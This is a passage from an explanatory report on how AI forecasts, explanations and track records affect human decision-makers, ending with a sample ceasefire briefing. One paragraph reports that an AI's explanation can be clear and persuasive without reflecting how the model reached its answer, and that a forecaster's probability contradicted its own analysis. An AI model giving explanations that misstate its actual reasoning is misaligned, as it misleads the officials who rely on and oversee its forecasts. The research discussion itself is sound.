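| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
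|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On logic questions, the AI's explanations helped people follow right answers and correct wrong ones. On visual puzzles, explanations from an older model did not improve accuracy. People who read them corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though the differences between formats were not statistically significant. In a separate study of 27 people, explanations of the AI's answers to such puzzles raised confidence but not accuracy. The main experiments had only 20 people per format, so the exact figures are unreliable. The contrast still makes sense, because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question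 more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern.

The official can only partly check the reasons for a forecast. She can find out whether the rebels have really split, but she can't easily check whether the evidence adds up to 37% rather than 50%. A few factual claims with sources will therefore help her more than a long essay, which may only make her more confident. Longer explanations had that effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

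The reasons may also differ from the process that produced the number. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. FutureSearch's forecaster gave an outcome a 25% chance even though its own analysis pointed towards it. The official should treat the reasons as claims about the ceasefire, not as an account of how the AI produced the 37%.

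### Asking for the official's own estimate first

An official who writes down her own estimate before seeing the AI's has to think about the question, and she leaves a record of how far the forecast moved her. This could protect her from anchoring, but the best available test found no such benefit. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether loan specialists gave an estimate before seeing all the information. The early estimate had no systematic effect on their decisions or final estimates, and neither did seeing the AI's score before the application. The test was limited because only about a tenth of cases omitted the early estimate, and the specialists had no useful knowledge of their own to protect.

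Decision-makers may also become committed to their early estimates. In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 people, participants were less likely to adopt a conflicting AI answer if they had been confident in their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI too little weight almost entirely because they overrated their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Brief calibration training before the first estimate might therefore help more than assurances about the AI's quality.

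Asking officials for their own estimate before showing them the AI's forecast may do more to maintain their effort. People in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. An official who first sees a forecast of 3% may likewise stop reading, even if she has a report that the AI has never seen.

The case for recording estimates before seeing the AI forecast is strongest for groups. If five officials do this, the chair can see how much they disagreed and can treat the forecast as one of six estimates.

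### A briefing on the ceasefire

Suppose the official has already written down her estimate of 60%. A short briefing line could then read:

> The AI advisor estimates a 37% chance (slightly more than one in three) that the ceasefire will collapse within 90 days. Confidence in the evidence is low because the system found only three news stories and no reports from monitors, and its five runs ranged from 30 to 45%. Of 140 past events to which it gave a probability in that range, 52 happened. The forecast that the ceasefire will probably hold is based mainly on the withdrawal of artillery by both armies (UN statement, Tuesday). A split among the rebels would raise the estimate most.

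Nobody has tested this combination on officials. The track record and the checkable reason have the most direct support, which comes from experiments in which people had to tell good advice from bad. The confidence statement is based on the War College experiment and is worded to avoid a second percentage that readers could confuse with the forecast. The range is described only as the spread of the runs, so that readers don't misinterpret it.

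The line keeps the exact figure because its readers may have different thresholds, though "about 35%" would serve nearly as well.

If the official's threshold is 20%, neither her own estimate nor the AI's supports keeping her staff in place. If it is 40%, the two estimates support different decisions, and she knows from the briefing to call the monitors next and ask whether the artillery has really gone.
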